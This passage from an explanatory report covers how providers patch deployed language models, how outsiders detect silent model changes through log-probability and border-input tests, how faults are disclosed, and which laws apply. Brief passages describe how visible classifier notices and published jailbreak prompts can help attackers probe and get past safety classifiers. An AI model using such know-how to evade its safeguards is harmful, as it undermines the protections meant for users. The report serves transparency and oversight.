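This works only if customers can see the filter. A researcher who measured dosage errors in October and again in December would get different results from the same snapshot and might attribute the difference to the wrong cause. The company should give the filter its own version number, return that number with every answer, and announce each change. Anthropic does part of this on its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which dates an update to its biology classifier to 6 August 2026. The update reached Anthropic's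 own apps and platform first and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. For a while, the same model name came with different filters depending on where a customer bought access.

Providers also have to watch for exceptions that keep a faulty version in use. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. This is harmless when the model is merely old, but if the company in the example sold such access to the September snapshot, it would have to keep the dosage filter in place for those customers.

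### The rerouting of sensitive chats

In September 2025 OpenAI made an unusual forced safety update by changing which model answered. On 2 September it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT switching models mid-conversation. According to The Decoder, they identified one of the models as "gpt-5-chat-safety", and one user's technical review found that it answered harmless emotional prompts and questions about the chatbot's persona. A second model seemed to handle requests that might be illegal. Nick Turley explained only afterwards that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a far broader category than acute distress.

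Paying customers objected that the model menu no longer reliably determined which model answered them. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not stop ChatGPT from switching models and often could not tell when it had. According to Turley, ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. But users would have to suspect a switch before they thought to ask. Some people did see a label. The forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes a message saying that GPT-5 had answered, while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

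OpenAI's advance notice was accurate, since it gave acute distress only as an example of what would trigger the router. But it left out the things users complained about: the start date, the other subjects, and any way to see when the router had switched models. The evidence on how widely the router did this is weak because it comes mainly from users' own experiments.

Anthropic later chose a more visible design. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the app usually passes it to a Claude Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off the switching, in which case the classifier still runs and a blocked request pauses the conversation.

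That visibility has two drawbacks. Someone trying to get around the classifier learns at once which messages trigger it, and a person in distress might read a notice about a change of model as a rejection. Neither drawback applies to the medication-dose filter, since a parent gains from knowing that a safety check withheld an answer and that a pharmacist can help.

### Detecting changes from outside

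Users noticed the rerouting because the tone of the answers changed. Smaller changes are much harder to spot, and the results of the best-known early attempt to measure them were easy to misread.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

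Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, objected that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was checking. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unedited even if the program was correct. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and on the revised test accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

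The change still mattered despite the criticism, because it would have broken software that ran GPT-4's code directly. But the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI had announced as different, so it is not evidence that anyone secretly altered a fixed version.

#### Tracking log probabilities

Catching a secret change requires querying the same version repeatedly, which gets expensive with ordinary tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test, which sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to the most likely tokens. These are far more informative than the token itself because they can shift while the chosen token stays the same.

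They also vary slightly from one request to the next, for the reasons of rounding and batch size described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. For each token they average the log probability over one set of requests and over a later set, and calculate:

S = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The software combines the two sets, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S. It repeats this many times. If almost none of the random splits gives an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

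The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored 0.915 at telling an altered model from the original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two rival methods, a set of 100 algebra questions and a comparison of longer answers, scored 0.878 and 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint (one model as served by one provider) would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

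They then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Chutes had 11 suspected changes across the 71 endpoints checked, Fireworks had nine across 14, xAI had one, and OpenAI had none across 19.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, since the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

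OpenAI's count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because the researchers had no confirmed cases to learn from, they set a high threshold for live alarms, requiring S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. If a change doubled the probability of half the tokens and halved the probability of the rest, S would be only 0.69, too low to raise an alarm. The live results are therefore most likely to reveal large changes, such as a different model or system prompt.

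Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. A provider that hosts an open model still controls its software, hardware and arithmetic precision, so these models can change even though customers might expect them to be the most stable. The method can't identify what changed, so an alarm is a reason to run fuller tests but isn't by itself evidence of a safety patch.

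#### Adapters are harder to see

Every method struggled with adapters, which is the most important result for safety patches. Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights of a small Qwen model about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

However, their adapters were trained unusually lightly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was one in a million, and developers commonly train adapters at about 100 times that rate. The adapters also had rank 8 and changed only some of each layer's matrices. A patch like dose-2, with rank 16 and 2,400 examples, would probably change the weights much more. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow training leaves traces on unrelated text, which suggests that even the letter "x" might reveal such a patch. Nobody has tested this on a real safety patch.

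#### Detection without log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which describes B3IT, a method for detecting changes that needs only the model's answers. B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer.

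If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by g and the temperature is T, the model picks the leader with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

For an exact tie, g is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose a small patch raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 50.2%, too small a change for any practical test to detect. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 the model picks that token practically every time. Lowering the temperature magnifies the patch's effect, but only on a tied prompt. If one token already leads clearly, the model picks it every time at low temperatures, both before and after the patch.

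To find border inputs, B3IT sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt whose top two answers are exactly tied passes this check 75% of the time. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. B3IT then resends the chosen prompts at intervals and raises an alarm if the mix of answers changes. The team tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers.

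Providers have since removed access to much of this evidence on their newest models. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API version of 21 October 2026, and earlier API versions already rejected custom values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Outsiders now have fewer easy ways to check that a supposedly fixed model version has not changed, and have to compare many full answers instead. The companies may have had good technical reasons for these restrictions, and log probabilities can help a rival extract secrets about a model.

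That slower method can still work. Kempf and colleagues used it to find undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes fine-tuned models that answered some prompts differently through OpenAI's newer API than through its older one. The difference appeared every time at temperature zero, which makes random variation an unlikely cause. The researchers suspected that the newer API encodes prompts differently, but only OpenAI could check this.

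Providers could make such detective work unnecessary by returning the version's root hash with each answer. Customers could then see that something had changed, and auditors could compare the hash with the company's registry. Customers would still have to trust the provider to report the hash honestly, so outside tests would remain useful as a check.

### How much to disclose, and when

A full account of a fault helps users protect themselves, but it can also help someone exploit the fault before the provider fixes it. A widely used compromise in software security is to delay publishing the details, but only up to a deadline. In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, adopted a policy that normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time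 to install the fix. The deadline matters as much as the delay, because a vendor that could postpone publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry.

The extra 30 days protect people who haven't yet updated. Users of a hosted chatbot don't install anything, so most have the fix as soon as the provider finishes its rollout. The provider still has to consider slower channels, including fixed snapshots, cloud partners and weights that people have downloaded. For downloadable weights, releasing the patch may reveal the fault. Petrowitsch and colleagues could often identify what a model had learned by examining only the change in its weights.

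A software update usually closes a particular hole, but a patch against a jailbreak may block the reported wording and miss a close variant. The original prompt can therefore help attackers work out such variants long after the fix. For this reason, a provider can reasonably withhold the exact prompt for longer, or permanently, while publishing the type of fault, the affected versions and the failure rates before and after the patch.

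Secrecy makes little sense for the medication-dose faults. No attacker gains much from learning that a chatbot gives bad advice about painkillers, but a person who took that advice may need help today. The invented company should therefore tell the public as soon as it confirms the fault, even if the only protection so far is a filter that blocks 80% of the errors. Its notice might read:

> Since 12 October 2026, the chatbot has sometimes told people who take blood thinners that a common painkiller is safe for them. The painkiller may be unsafe for them. Anyone who acted on such an answer should speak to a pharmacist or doctor today. A filter now blocks most of these answers, and the company is testing a full correction.

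A public notice will miss many of the people who received wrong answers. At 60 wrong answers a day, three weeks of full release would have produced 1,260. The filter that catches new errors can also search saved conversations, where it should find about 1,000 of these answers, and the company can add a warning to each affected conversation. Searching people's medical questions raises a privacy problem, so the software should add the warnings automatically, without showing the conversations to staff.

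Developers need different information, so the company should give them a list of affected snapshots, the filter's version number, the date dose-3 becomes available, and the known side effects, including the small rise in refusals. It would also help to publish the text of any changed prompt, as xAI has done since May 2025, but this would not show developers what changed in an adapter.

Some faults fall between these cases. If the September model gave an overdose as its answer only when a user phrased the question in a certain way, that wording could help both a hospital checking its own app and someone who wanted to cause harm. The company could share the wording only with hospitals at first and publish the other details of the fault immediately. It should write the date for fuller disclosure into the change record when it approves the patch, because a company that sets the date later will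 usually find a reason to wait.

### When a patch triggers legal duties

Most of the current rules on advanced AI apply to whole models or to catastrophic risks, so a small safety patch seldom triggers them. The table shows how they apply to the medication-dose patch.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does this patch trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modifying another company's model | Training with more than a third of the original model's computation | No |
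| EU AI Act, for the model's own provider | A change that makes the technical documentation out of date | Probably, but only an update to the documents |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A change that undermines the case for accepting severe risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | No |
| White House accord | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | Unknown |

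#### The European Union

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modified version. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. An adapter comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

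Suppose the invented 8-billion-weight model learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. If the patch's 2,400 answers average 500 tokens and the team trains on them three times, the patch takes at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. A clinic that trained its own dosage adapter on the model would therefore not become the provider of a new model.

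The company that made the model is already its provider, and under the guidelines its later training is part of the same model's life. But the AI Act requires the company to keep its technical documentation up to date, including the description of how it trained the model, and to give accurate information to businesses that build on the model. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which also commits them to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The regulator can request these documents, but the company does not have to notify the regulator of each patch.

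The Code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the invented model's total. A company that has signed the chapter must update its safety report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the severe risks no longer holds. If the company's own change to the model is the reason, it must finish the update before releasing the change. A patch that corrects wrong doses on a frontier model would rarely require an update, but a patch that made the same model more willing to discuss dangerous chemistry might, even if it altered few weights.

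A provider may have to report a fault in its model even when it doesn't have to report the patch. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and under the Code they have ten days to make a first report after learning that their model may have been involved in a death. If a frontier model's dosage advice killed a child, the provider could have to report the death to the regulator even if it never released a patch.

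#### The United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and the invented model is far below that threshold.

For larger models, the law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" open. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company could set the threshold so high that no patch would ever require a report, but it would have to publish that threshold.

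SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Ordinary bad medical advice doesn't count, but an unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury does. If an employee bypassed review and merged a faulty adapter, and a patient was harmed as a result, the company would have to report it to the state. An unauthorised edit to the system prompt, like the one at xAI in May 2025, could do as much damage, but that part of the definition wouldn't apply because it covers only the weights.

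In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due under the accord by 31 January 2027. These could well include rules about who may change a deployed model. Such rules would cover small patches more directly than any of the laws above, because they would apply to how a company makes a change, regardless of its size.
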